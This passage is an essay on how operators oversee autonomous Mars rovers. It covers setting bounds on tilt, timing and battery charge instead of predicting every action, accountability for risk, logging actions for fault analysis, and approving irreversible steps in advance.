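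During a landing there is no time to ask, so people can contribute only by deciding beforehand which responses the lander may use.

People are most valuable when a fault makes the approved activities inadequate. In IFLScience's *Perseverance Has Completed A Marathon On Mars And It Will Break Another*, Maimone recalls how operators kept the older rovers working after motors failed. Opportunity's team drove with the arm held out in front, and Curiosity's team had to rework its drilling method. Spirit's drivers dragged a dead wheel, which uncovered white silica and led to one of the mission's best scientific results. A planner that only arranges approved activities could not have made these changes. A robot that learns on site might find a new way to drive, but it took scientists to recognise why the silica mattered.

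Accountability is another reason to involve people. If NASA loses a rover, someone has to explain why the risk was acceptable, and software cannot take that responsibility. An engineer can take it by approving the tilt limit, the failure budget and the evidence behind them, without approving every turn of the wheels.

Human control can also fail. Opportunity's drivers chose the "blind drive" that trapped it in 2005, and operators' errors ended the Viking 1 and Mars Global Surveyor missions. The useful comparison is between the mistakes people and robots make on the same decisions, but there is little direct evidence on this.

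### Should operators predict actions or bounds?

For most activities, operators should predict the bounds on a robot's behaviour, such as its maximum tilt, latest finishing time and lowest battery charge. Predicting every action soon becomes impractical, because ten activities that can each finish early, on time or late produce 59,049 combinations. If a drive follows those activities, a single cutoff time for them protects its scheduled start in every combination.

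Loosening a robot's limits makes its individual actions harder to predict. Verma reports that, after thousands of simulations, Perseverance's team raised the rover's tilt limit to 24 degrees and reduced the required clearance under its body to 20 centimetres. The rover can now consider paths it would previously have rejected, so operators are less able to predict which path it will take, though they still know the steepest tilt it should accept.

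Bounds have to be narrow enough to be useful. Perseverance can drive 412 metres in a day, and scientists could not aim an instrument at a particular rock if they knew only that the rover had stopped somewhere along that distance. The rover's map-matching software helps by giving operators an accurate position after the drive. Bounds set for each activity separately can also miss harmful combinations, so Curiosity's team checks activities in pairs.

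Operators can test their predictions against what the robot actually does. Suppose they expect the battery to end the day between 50% and 60% charged on nine days out of ten. If it does so on only 70 of the next 100 days, their range is too narrow or their model is wrong. They can run this test without predicting any of the individual schedules.

After a fault, operators need to know exactly what the rover did. The rover should record its actions and the measurements it used to make each choice, so that engineers can repeat the sequence on a duplicate rover. A record of only the limits it obeyed would not be enough to find the cause.

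Operators should also know the robot's next action before it does something it can't undo, if there is time to ask them. Perseverance's pause after drilling gives people a chance to look for a core before the rover seals the tube. A robot climbing down a vent on Enceladus might not be able to hold its position for the hours a reply from Earth would take. Its operators could approve the conditions for each further step in advance, such as how firmly the ice must hold, and require the robot to climb back while it still can if those conditions aren't met.
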